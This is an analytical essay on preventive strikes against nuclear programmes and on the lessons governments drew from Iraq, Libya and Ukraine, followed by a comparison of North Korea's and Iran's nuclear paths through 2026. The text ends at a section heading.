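In a rough calculation, whether the raid on Osirak delayed or hastened an Iraqi bomb depends on the inspectors. If the reactor had started in 1982 and Iraq had secretly made 1 kilogram of plutonium a year, it would have had 5 kilograms, enough for a first bomb, in 1987. The enrichment effort that began in 1981 would have produced enough material in 1994, so the raid caused a delay of about seven years. If inspectors had instead blocked the plutonium and Iraq had turned to enrichment in 1985, the same 13-year effort would have produced the material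 in 1998, so the raid brought the date forward by four years.

*The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a CIA assessment, called Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The State Department's intelligence branch accurately predicted years of Iraqi efforts to evade inspectors, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021).

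The raid also bears on whether a weak state needs a world with two great powers to be safe. Iraq had a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union in 1981, but it did not protect the reactor. Israel had the protection of the United States. The UN Security Council condemned Israel, and Washington held back deliveries of F-16s but resumed them within months. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Osirak Air Raid* show that Reagan had approved a strategy of harsh criticism that would still "draw the line on punishment".

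### Syria and the timing of an attack

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb it. According to President George W. Bush's memoirs, American intelligence had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, and he declined to attack on that evidence. Israel had much the same information and decided to attack. In the model, the two governments could agree on *p* and still disagree about attacking, because a Syrian bomb would have been far worse for Israel than for the United States.

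Israel did not officially acknowledge the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating, and Syria denied that it had lost a reactor. No evidence has emerged that it rebuilt one. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the Osirak raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, wrote that after the two attacks the Iraqi and Syrian programmes "were never fully resumed". The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* objects that this ignores what Iraq did in the 1980s. Yadlin's claim is more convincing about Syria, although the civil war that began there in 2011 would have made a secret reactor hard to finish anyway.

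Braut-Hegghammer's International Security policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, offers an explanation for the difference between such cases. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive or fail to find another supplier. A state that can already make its own nuclear material can rebuild faster, and its scientists and officials have a greater stake in continuing. Attacking such a state may push a divided leadership into building a bomb. She presents this as a plausible hypothesis. The evidence for it is thin because, by her count, only three attacks have been aimed narrowly at a nuclear programme: Osirak, al-Kibar and the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway in 1942–43.

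*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) draws on a broader study of the effects of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed programmes modestly, while wartime attacks did less because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the attacker's case under international law is weakest.

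### Whether the time gained is useful

An attack that delays a programme allows time for the government to change, sanctions to take effect, or diplomats to reach a deal. It is hard to credit sabotage with much of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, however. Supporters of pressure on Iran can point out that Stuxnet and the first killings of scientists came before the deal, but sanctions also tightened in those years, and Iran roughly doubled its number of centrifuges before it agreed to limits.

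Kroenig has argued that strikes deter other governments too. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem*, a critical opinion piece, quotes his view that after the American strikes on Iran in 2025, any leader tempted to start an illegal programme must consider "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". This agrees with Debs and Monteiro's claim that threats of war stop most programmes before they start. But his argument holds only if the Pentagon would find out in time, and the strikes give other governments as much reason to hide a programme as to forgo one. CNAS's *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025), published days after the strikes, warned that they might have brought about what they were meant to prevent.

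Braut-Hegghammer argues that a strike can delay a nuclear program, but a government that still worries about its security will probably use the delay to build weapons. She recommends combining force with incentives to stop. This is difficult in practice because an attack gives the target less reason to trust the attacker to keep a bargain.

Attacks can also make later intelligence worse. Iraq used the ruins of Osirak as evidence that its nuclear ambitions were over, and in 1991 inspectors were shocked by how much it had achieved in secret. That surprise made intelligence agencies less willing to believe Iraq when it later said it had disarmed, which contributed to their mistakes before the 2003 invasion.

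## What governments concluded from Iraq, Libya and Ukraine

Many people conclude from recent wars that strong states attack opponents that have no nuclear weapons or have given them up, and leave alone those that have them. On Line Opinion (2026), an Australian commentary site, states this in nearly those terms and names Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi among the leaders who died after going without nuclear weapons. It also quotes a speech of 23 March 2026 in which Kim Jong Un said events had vindicated North Korea's decision to "permanently secure our nuclear arsenal".

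The lesson is useful to a government only if disarming made the attack more likely, a bomb would have prevented it, and the government could have got or kept a bomb in time. The table shows the three cases people usually cite, followed by the other three states that gave up actual weapons.

| State | What it gave up | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | A weapons programme, 1991 | American-led invasion, 2003 |
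| Libya | An unfinished programme, 2003–04 | NATO air campaign and rebel victory, 2011 |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 strategic Soviet warheads, by 1996 | Russian seizure of Crimea, 2014; full-scale invasion, 2022 |
| South Africa | Six bombs of its own, by 1991 | No attack |
| Kazakhstan | About 1,400 Soviet warheads, by 1995 | No attack |
| Belarus | About 80 Soviet warheads, by 1996 | No attack |

### Iraq disarmed and few believed it

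After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and kept sanctions in place to make it comply. Arms Control Today reported that American officials claimed before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and an active nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, found otherwise. It reported in its key findings that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and that there was no sign of a concerted effort to restart it.

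Iraq had made it hard to believe that it had disarmed. It secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so it could not easily prove later that they were gone. It admitted hiding missiles and components only after Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, defected in 1995. It stopped its nuclear scientists from leaving the country and gave them pay rises. Senior Iraqis told the Survey Group they assumed Saddam would restart the nuclear programme once sanctions ended. Two months before the invasion, the White House's *Global Message* (2003) reported "few if any signs" of a decision to disarm.

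The Bush administration was wrong about Iraq's weapons but had some grounds for doubting Saddam's intentions. Disarmament did not provoke this war. Iraq had given up its nuclear programme but failed to convince Washington of this, so it was still under suspicion and had no bomb to protect it. Saddam believed that his chemical and biological weapons had deterred the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. If so, the deterrent had stopped working by 2003, when American leaders thought he still had such weapons and invaded anyway.

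A nuclear weapon might have changed their minds, but Saddam had lost his chance to get one much earlier. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. After its defeat, Iraq would have had to hide the programme from inspectors who had the right to go almost anywhere.

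### Libya gave up a failing programme

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear weapons programme. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) reports that Libya let officials inspect ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites and remove or destroy all the key components. It calls Libya a model for changing a regime's behaviour without replacing it. Gaddafi got an end to most sanctions and full diplomatic relations with Washington. He was also invited to Paris, where he met President Sarkozy twice, according to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011).

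Gaddafi had been far from having a bomb. In 1973 Libya tried to buy 20 calutrons, machines that enrich uranium with magnets, but the French government blocked the sale. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, a foreign expert worked on centrifuges in Libya from the 1980s until 1992, but by then the country still could not produce one that ran. Libya later ordered 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's smuggling network. Most of the parts that arrived were casings, without the fast-spinning rotors needed to enrich uranium. Gaddafi claimed in July 2009 that Libya had been close to making a weapon, but he had an obvious interest in exaggerating what he had given up.

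If Gaddafi had refused the deal to give up his nuclear programme, he would have had just over seven years before the 2011 uprising to build the weapon Libya had failed to build in three decades. He would also have lost his main supplier, because A.Q. Khan's network fell apart in early 2004. Realistically, refusing would have left him under sanctions with an exposed and stalled programme in the year after the invasion of Iraq.

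The uprising against Gaddafi began in February 2011. His forces were closing in on Benghazi, the rebels' main city, when the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians on 17 March. American strikes began two days later. AFRICOM's *Statement Regarding Use of Force in Libya* (2011), from the US military command for Africa, described them as limited in nature, duration and scope. The White House denied seeking regime change, but NATO took over the campaign and kept bombing until rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

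North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament "a mode of aggression" in which the United States talked its victim into giving up its weapons and then attacked it (*Nuclear Weapons and the Libyan Intervention*, The National Interest). State Department spokesman Mark Toner replied that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its renunciation of nuclear weapons (Hwang 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*).

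Toner was probably right about the motive. Libya's disarmament was not the reason for the bombing, and nobody could have planned in 2003 for a revolt in 2011. But his reply doesn't address the stronger part of the North Korean argument, that Libya's lack of a bomb let other countries intervene at little risk. CFR's *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea* quotes an unnamed South Korean who expected the North's leaders to threaten nuclear use if their own rule ever collapsed: "Even if they are bluffing, it's going to change the entire strategy." A bomb would have been almost useless to Gaddafi against Libyan rebels, but if it had kept NATO's aircraft away, he might well have won.

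### Ukraine's warheads and the Budapest Memorandum

The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* finds the same misplaced optimism in Ukraine's decision to disarm. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to defend it, and American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a commitment like the one NATO members have.

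Ukrainian leaders now speak of the memorandum with some bitterness. Days before the 2022 invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that if its signatories would not even meet to consult, Ukraine could doubt everything it had agreed to in 1994. In December 2024 the foreign ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness".

Analysts dispute whether Ukraine could have kept a working deterrent. Its troops guarded the weapons, but Moscow held the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers could probably have bypassed the locks, though perhaps not for a year or more. The long-range missiles were designed to hit the United States and were poorly suited to targets in nearby parts of Russia. The bombers' cruise missiles would have suited Ukraine better. Ukraine had uranium and a factory that built large missiles, but no plant for making or refurbishing warheads, which deteriorate with age.

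In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993), John Mearsheimer argued that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons because it could not otherwise defend itself against Russia and no Western state would guarantee its security. Steven Miller answered in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* that Ukraine would struggle to build a safe and survivable force, and that trying to build one would make a clash with Russia more likely.

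Mearsheimer was right about the danger and about the West, but Miller's objection still applies to the years before Ukraine could have had a usable arsenal. Ukraine would have been trying to take control of the weapons while Russia had strong reasons to stop it and Washington also wanted it to give them up. Its economy shrank by more than a fifth in 1994 alone, and it needed Russian fuel and Western aid. If Ukraine had survived that period with a usable arsenal, Russia would have been much less likely to invade in 2014 or 2022. Ukraine might also have used the warheads to bargain for something better than assurances, although no government was offering a real guarantee.

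Ukraine differs from Iraq and Libya because the dominant state did not attack it. The United States armed Ukraine but refused to fight for it, and President Biden said that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Russia's arsenal therefore protected Russia from American intervention, which supports the claim that a bomb deters the dominant state. But the arsenal did not deter Ukraine from sending troops across the border in August 2024 and holding part of Russia's Kursk region for months.

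### Lessons that changed policy and lessons that justified it

Officials have good reason to cite Iraq and Libya whether or not those wars influenced them. A government that already wants a bomb can use another country's defeat to justify its program to its own people and to foreign critics. Telling whether a war changed a policy requires comparing what the government did before and after it.

North Korea's best-known statement on Iraq came from its foreign ministry on 6 April 2003, about two weeks into the war. According to Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 07 April, 2003* (2003), the ministry said the war had shown that letting inspectors disarm a country does not prevent a war but "rather sparks" one. It concluded that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could protect a country. KCNA's *DPRK will not make any concession or compromise*, a state news agency commentary of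 29 March, had already claimed that North Korea would have met "the same miserable fate" as Iraq if it had accepted inspections.

North Korea's nuclear policy predated the March 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Supporting Online Material* (Hayes and Bruce, 2011) reproduces a statement of 25 October 2002 in which North Korea said it was "entitled to possess" nuclear weapons. The country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003.

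The April statement did appear to make one new claim, that even a non-aggression treaty with the United States, which North Korea had requested in October, would not prevent a war. An American analyst told the New York Times that this was "an earthquake". If so, the effect was brief or tactical, because by July 2005 North Korea was again calling a nuclear-free peninsula the dying wish of its founder, Kim Il Sung. That September it agreed in principle to give up its weapons, in a joint statement that included an American assurance against attack.

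North Korea's statements on Libya are even weaker evidence, since it had already tested two nuclear devices before the 2011 intervention. AFP reported that KCNA cited Saddam and Gaddafi again in January 2016, after the country's fourth test. The Wilson Center's *North Korea’s Lesson from Gaddafi* says that Libya seems to have reinforced North Korea's reliance on nuclear weapons, and the evidence supports little more than that. The intervention may have made any future disarmament deal harder to reach without having caused the arsenal.

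In March 2011 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, also used Libya to defend what his government was already doing. In *Iran News Round Up*, Alfoneh, Majidyar and Rubin translate his complaint that Gaddafi had "assembled his nuclear facilities and delivered it to the Westerners" in response to "simple and hollow threats". According to Reuters' *Iran's Khamenei*, he compared Libya's rewards to candy for a child and boasted that Iran had expanded its facilities every year. Yet four years later Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment, though it kept about 5,000 working centrifuges. Khamenei may have learned from Libya not to hand over everything, but he may equally have thought so all along.

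The clearest sign of a war changing a nuclear policy is Libya's decision to disarm after the invasion of Iraq. In September 2003 a spokesman for Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, said Gaddafi had told Berlusconi by telephone that he would do whatever the Americans wanted because he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. The remark is second-hand, and Libya had been looking for a way out of its isolation since the 1990s, so fear was probably not the only reason. Still, Libya gave up its programme within nine months of the invasion. The same war gave North Korea an argument for arming, perhaps because North Korea could already do terrible damage to Seoul and Libya had nothing comparable.

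### Opponents that nobody invaded

People remember Iraq and Libya because their governments fell. To judge the risk of going without a bomb, one also has to count the opponents of the United States that had no bomb and were left alone. Monteiro lists four American interstate wars from 1991 to 2011, over Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, to which one can add the Libyan campaign. One reasonable list of non-nuclear governments that were on bad terms with Washington for much of the period from 1991 to 2024 has 14 entries:

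- American-led or NATO forces helped to overthrow three: Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya.
- American forces bombed three others without trying to overthrow them by invasion: Sudan, Syria and Yugoslavia.
- The United States did not attack the territory of the remaining eight: Belarus, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Zimbabwe.

The United States has since attacked two of those eight. It bombed Iran in 2025 and went to war with it in 2026, and its forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Even so, most of these governments went decades without a nuclear weapon or an invasion.

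The United States has never invaded a nuclear-armed opponent, but it has had only three in the same period: Russia, China and, since 2006, North Korea. If the bomb made no difference and each faced the same 3-in-14 risk of overthrow as the other opponents, the chance that all three would escape would be (11/14)³, or about 49 percent. The record alone is therefore weak evidence that the bomb deters invasion, and Russia and China would be very hard to invade even if they had no nuclear weapons. The argument for deterrence rests mainly on the damage the bomb could do.

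South Africa is the best-known case of a state that gave up its own weapons safely. It built six bombs, had dismantled them by 1991 and announced this in 1993, and no one attacked it. But President F. W. de Klerk gave them up after Cuban troops had agreed to leave neighbouring Angola and the Soviet threat had faded, and his government wanted to end its isolation. Because South Africa disarmed when it had become safer, its experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a country that disarmed while facing a powerful enemy. Kazakhstan and Belarus kept close ties with Russia, the neighbour most able to attack them. Of the four states that gave up actual weapons, only Ukraine turned out to have a serious enemy, which suggests that the safety of disarming depends on whether such an enemy remains.

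The lesson holds best for a government that already has a usable bomb and a much stronger enemy. Such a government would be unwise to trade the bomb for a written promise that no one is bound to enforce. The record is much less encouraging for a government without a bomb. Of the eight opponents that the United States left alone until 2024, only Iran had a serious nuclear programme, while Iraq, Libya and Syria all had one at some point and all came under attack. Quarrelsome governments may be more likely both to seek the bomb and to end up at war, but a government that starts a programme today would still be vulnerable for years before it had a weapon.

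## North Korea, which built the bomb, and Iran, which stopped short

North Korea survived its years of vulnerability and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Iran stopped at the point where it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Something other than the bomb must have protected North Korea at first, because it almost certainly had no usable weapon in 1994, when the United States considered bombing its reactor. People often overlook this and compare the two countries as if the bomb were the only difference between them.

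### How states go about getting a bomb

Most research on proliferation asks why states want nuclear weapons. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, asked how they try to get them and named four strategies: hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb*, argues that the fear of preventive action drives much of the choice. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book, sets out its theory as a series of questions, roughly as follows:

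1. Does the state face an acute threat? If not, it develops useful technology and leaves the matter open (technical hedging).
2. Has a great power formally promised to defend it? If so, it shortens the time it would need to build a bomb, in case the promise fails (insurance hedging). Japan is the standard example.
3. Do its leaders agree that they want the bomb? If not, the state puts many of the pieces in place without deciding to build one (hard hedging).
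4. Is it too strong for outsiders to stop? If so, it builds the bomb as fast as it can (sprinting), as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
5. Does a major power have its own reasons to tolerate the programme? If so, the state builds the bomb under that power's protection (sheltered pursuit), as Pakistan did in the 1980s. If not, it has to build in secret (hiding).

A weak state that opposes the dominant state and has no patron can therefore only hide its programme, which rarely works. According to another review (NDU Press, 2024), ten states hid a programme and only South Africa got a bomb that way. The states that hid also tended to have strong enemies and little protection, so they may have failed as much because of their situation as because of the strategy.

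Iran ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 2003 and has hedged since. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, finds that by 2023 Iran met all of Narang's criteria for a hard hedger: it could make weapons-grade material, had done theoretical work on weapons, had missiles to carry them, and was openly debating whether to build a bomb.

North Korea is harder to classify. Narang thinks it could not have got the bomb without Chinese shelter, according to MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*. But it also hid part of its programme, acquiring centrifuge technology from Khan's smuggling network in the late 1990s, and after 2003 it worked on plutonium more or less openly. China had also promised in a 1961 treaty to defend North Korea, so the second question, read literally, would make the country an insurance hedger. The scheme works only if North Korea's leaders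 did not trust China's promise, which is also how Debs and Monteiro explain the case.

### What protected North Korea before it had a weapon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992, when they found signs of undeclared plutonium production. It refused them access to suspect sites, and by June 1994 the United States had a plan to bomb the nuclear complex at Yongbyon. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) describes how South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, summoned the American ambassador and pleaded with him to stop the strike. Kim told President Clinton that a war would kill countless people and ruin the South Korean economy.

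In his memoir, Kim takes credit for stopping the attack, but he may have exaggerated his part. Former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang that month and gave Washington an alternative to attacking. This led to the Agreed Framework, a deal that froze North Korea's plutonium production until 2002. Kim's two successors, Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun, also opposed the use of force. Roh wrote that he had talked the Americans out of surgical strikes.

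All three governed a country whose capital lies within range of North Korean artillery. Anderson and Press (2025), in *Lost Seoul?*, collect estimates of what that artillery could do, including one of up to 300,000 deaths in the first few days. Their own model gives far lower figures. If North Korea shelled Seoul during a crisis, with both sides already on alert, about 2,600 civilians would die in the city. If it achieved surprise and its troops performed unexpectedly well, about 4,600 would die. The numbers are lower mainly for three reasons:

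- Past bombardments of cities killed fewer people per shell than most estimates assume.
- South Korean and American forces would quickly destroy guns that gave away their positions by firing.
- People in Seoul would take shelter.

The model leaves out chemical shells, the injured, and the smaller towns near the border. It also describes today's forces, so it can't show that leaders in 1994 were wrong to be afraid. A study by Bruce Bennett of the RAND Corporation, cited by Anderson and Press, estimated that around 1995 North Korea might have been able to fire 200,000 long-range rounds into the South on the first day. American commanders told Clinton in May 1994 that a full war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in 90 days. The artillery deterred an attack because decision-makers believed figures like these.

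The cost of a preventive war to the attacker (*W*) was high, and South Korea would have borne most of it. If a strike led to war, the United States would have needed South Korean bases and troops, so Seoul had something close to a veto.

China also protected North Korea. It did not want North Korea to have nuclear weapons, and it voted for UN sanctions after every nuclear test. But it was more afraid that the North Korean state would collapse, which could send refugees into China and bring American troops to its border. So China kept trading with North Korea and opposed measures that might bring down its government. When the IAEA's board referred North Korea to the UN Security Council in February 2003, China resisted any penalty, and the Council only expressed concern.

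38 North argues that South Korea's unwillingness to risk war in 1994 was the decisive factor. It accepts that geography made a strike more dangerous for South Korea than for Israel, but argues that leaders still had a choice. Its best evidence is a private remark Kim Young-sam made to an American diplomat fourteen years later, that a strike would have left everyone better off. By then North Korea had tested a bomb and the feared war had not happened, so his regret is weak evidence about whether the risk was worth taking at the time. The explanations based on China and South Korea are also compatible, because South Korea's refusal made an American attack less likely and China's trade made it harder for sanctions to work.

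### From withdrawal to arsenal

In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea with evidence of its secret enrichment programme, and the Agreed Framework collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 January 2003 and claimed that it took effect the next day, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal notice with one day left. It also restarted the Yongbyon reactor. The United States was then preparing to invade Iraq, and the occupation that followed tied down much of its army for years. This fits Monteiro's point that one preventive war can give other recalcitrant states time to arm.

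North Korea has tested six nuclear devices. Outside experts estimate their yields from the earthquakes the tests caused, so the figures are rough. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons.

| Test | Estimated yield in kilotons |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Under 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | A few |
| 12 February 2013 | Around 10 |
| 6 January 2016 | Around 10 |
| 9 September 2016 | About 15 to 25 |
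| 3 September 2017 | Well over 100 |

North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, was close to a failure, and for several years afterwards nobody knew whether the country could put a warhead on a missile. It therefore still had to rely for some time on whatever had protected it before the test. SIPRI estimates that it now has perhaps 60 warheads.

In September 2022 North Korea replaced an earlier law on its nuclear forces with one that openly allows first use. The law orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. It also permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership or on important strategic targets is imminent, or if it needs to stop a war from dragging on. Anderson and Press think the weakness of the North's conventional forces makes this policy more dangerous. If its artillery units collapsed as fast as they do in their model, its leaders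 would face pressure to make nuclear threats early to stop the war.

Kim Jong Un has used the war with Iran to justify his nuclear arsenal. In March 2026 he told North Korea's parliament that "the present situation clearly proves" the country was right to reject American pressure and "sweet talk", according to Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026). He called North Korea's nuclear status irreversible and indicated he would meet President Trump only if Washington accepted the country as a nuclear power.

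In June Kim Jong Un told a ruling party meeting that expanding the nuclear forces was the correct way to deal with an unpredictable world. The Express Tribune's *North Korea's Kim says country will exercise its position as nuclear state* (2026) reports that he also ordered a build-up of conventional weapons, including faster work on a 10,000-ton missile cruiser. The build-up makes military sense even for a government with 60 warheads, because a nuclear arsenal does little to deter limited attacks.

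These speeches, like North Korea's earlier statements on Iraq and Libya, are weak evidence of what caused its policy. After the American strikes on Iran in 2025, CSIS judged that the strikes had barely changed the odds of disarming North Korea. Yang Moo-jin, a professor in Seoul, expects North Korea to discuss limiting its arsenal but not eliminating it.

### Iran's option on a bomb

Iran's early weapons project, the Amad Plan, aimed to build a handful of missile warheads in secret. Brewer says Iran halted it in 2003 because of international pressure and the risk of attack. Iran then focused on enriching uranium, which it could defend as a peaceful activity, and preserved some of its weapons knowledge. Iran could offer to limit enrichment in exchange for an end to sanctions, as it did in the 2015 nuclear deal, or expand enrichment when other governments pressured it.

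Political scientists disagree about whether this kind of bargaining works. Tristan Volpe argues that a state has to convince others that it will build a bomb if they refuse its demands and that it won't if they agree. Greater nuclear capability makes the threat more believable but the promise less so. Volpe therefore thinks latency gives the most leverage when a state has just become able to make weapons material.

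Matthew Fuhrmann is more optimistic about latency, which he thinks can deter an attack if the state can make weapons material, has a great deal at stake, and is not clearly building a bomb. Brewer judges that Iran met all three conditions from 2023 to 2025, which makes its failure to deter an attack important evidence against the theory.

Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, three years after the United States left the 2015 deal. By October 2023 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks. It would still have had to turn the uranium into metal, shape it, and build it into a working device with explosives, which would probably have taken months or longer.

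At first Iran's position seemed to help. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, groups backed by Iran attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 170 times in under four months. The United States hit back at those groups but not at Iran. In November 2023 and March 2024 it also persuaded its European allies not to censure Iran at the IAEA, because it feared Iran would respond by expanding its programme. Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic agency, said in January 2024 that the country had already achieved deterrence. Brewer thinks latency contributed to American restraint, as did Washington's wish to prevent a regional war.

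Israel was much less cautious. On 1 April 2024 it bombed an Iranian consulate in Syria, and Iran responded with more than 300 missiles and drones. Iranian officials then began saying openly that they might build a bomb. The commander in charge of guarding the nuclear sites warned that an Israeli threat to them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel replied by destroying air defences that protected one of the sites.

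Iran's other means of deterring Israel then collapsed within a few weeks. In September Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. On 26 October, after another Iranian missile attack, Israel destroyed Iran's best air defences and much of its equipment for making missile fuel.

Iranian officials made fewer threats to build a bomb as the danger of an attack grew. Brewer infers that they had come to think the threats would invite one. Over the same period, Iranian scientists worked quietly on computer models, explosives and metals that could be used in a weapon, and by early 2025 Iran was reportedly looking into a crude device it could finish quickly. American and Israeli intelligence agencies noticed much of this but judged that Khamenei had not decided to build a bomb.

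Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear sites and killing scientists and senior commanders, and the United States joined in nine days later. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Brewer, they did not eliminate the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which was in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach.

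### The war of 2026 and the unverified uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, after widespread protests there. According to Brewer, they aimed to topple the government and destroy its conventional forces, which Iran's opponents feared it was rebuilding. The attacks killed Khamenei but did not bring down the government. UA.News' *Iran sets condition for IAEA inspections of nuclear sites* identifies his son, Mojtaba Khamenei, as supreme leader.

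The heaviest fighting wound down in April. In early December the war had still not formally ended, and Iran refused to discuss its nuclear programme until it had. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* lists Iran's other conditions as an end to the American naval blockade, war reparations, and the release of frozen assets. On 12 November, Trump suggested that no deal was needed, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

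Nobody outside Iran knows for certain where its enriched uranium is. The usual figure is 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), this is an estimate for 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and the IAEA cannot establish how much there is now. That stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms as the amount that could make one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. Iran also had about 8,600 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels, which inspectors cannot account for either.

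In its report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", meaning only that it could not check whether Iran had taken declared material for other uses. In July its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the agency believed the uranium was still at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). But a confidential IAEA report a month earlier had said the agency had no information on the stockpile, according to Ynetnews (*IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026).

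Barring inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating in wartime than in peacetime. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we put the chance that Iran had diverted uranium at 20 percent before learning that it had barred inspectors, and that a government that had diverted uranium would bar them 95 percent of the time. In peacetime, an innocent government might bar them 10 percent of the time, so the news should raise our estimate to about 70 percent. But an innocent government that fears another attack might bar them 80 percent of the time, because their findings could help its enemies choose targets, and then the estimate should rise only to about 23 percent. Iran does make this argument about targeting, and other governments have bombed its sites.

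Iran could still hide its stock of 60 percent uranium, which is small enough to move by truck. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. With a hidden plant and a hidden stock, Iran would have the main things it needed to make weapons-grade material in secret.

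### The referral and the debate about leaving the treaty

In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its obligations. It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News. China and Russia objected, and either can veto new penalties in the Council. The referral has changed little in practice because UN sanctions had returned a year earlier.

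It did add to an argument in Iran about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from Iranian state television's Press TV, reported on 12 November that calls to reconsider membership were growing, including in the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader. Supporters of leaving argue that the treaty did not protect Iran's declared sites from attack, and that the IAEA never condemned the attacks. On 29 November Eslami said the agency could not demand inspections until it condemned them. Eight days earlier, according to *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial in The Jewish Press, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi had called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line".

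Iran also has reasons to stay in the treaty. Membership lets it claim a right to peaceful enrichment and gives China and Russia a legal basis for taking its side. Withdrawal requires three months' notice, which would give Israel and the United States warning. When North Korea left, an attack on it would have endangered Seoul, and China was ready to block penalties. Iran has much less protection. It can also keep inspectors away from its most important sites without leaving. At the start of December it was still a member and had let inspectors visit its undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

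In Narang's scheme, a hard hedger stops hedging when its leaders agree that they want the bomb. If the war has produced that agreement, his theory predicts that Iran will hide its programme, because it is exposed to attack and no great power shelters it. Iran might then prefer to stay in the treaty, as Iraq did after Osirak, because a public withdrawal would draw attention to the programme.

### What brought on the attacks

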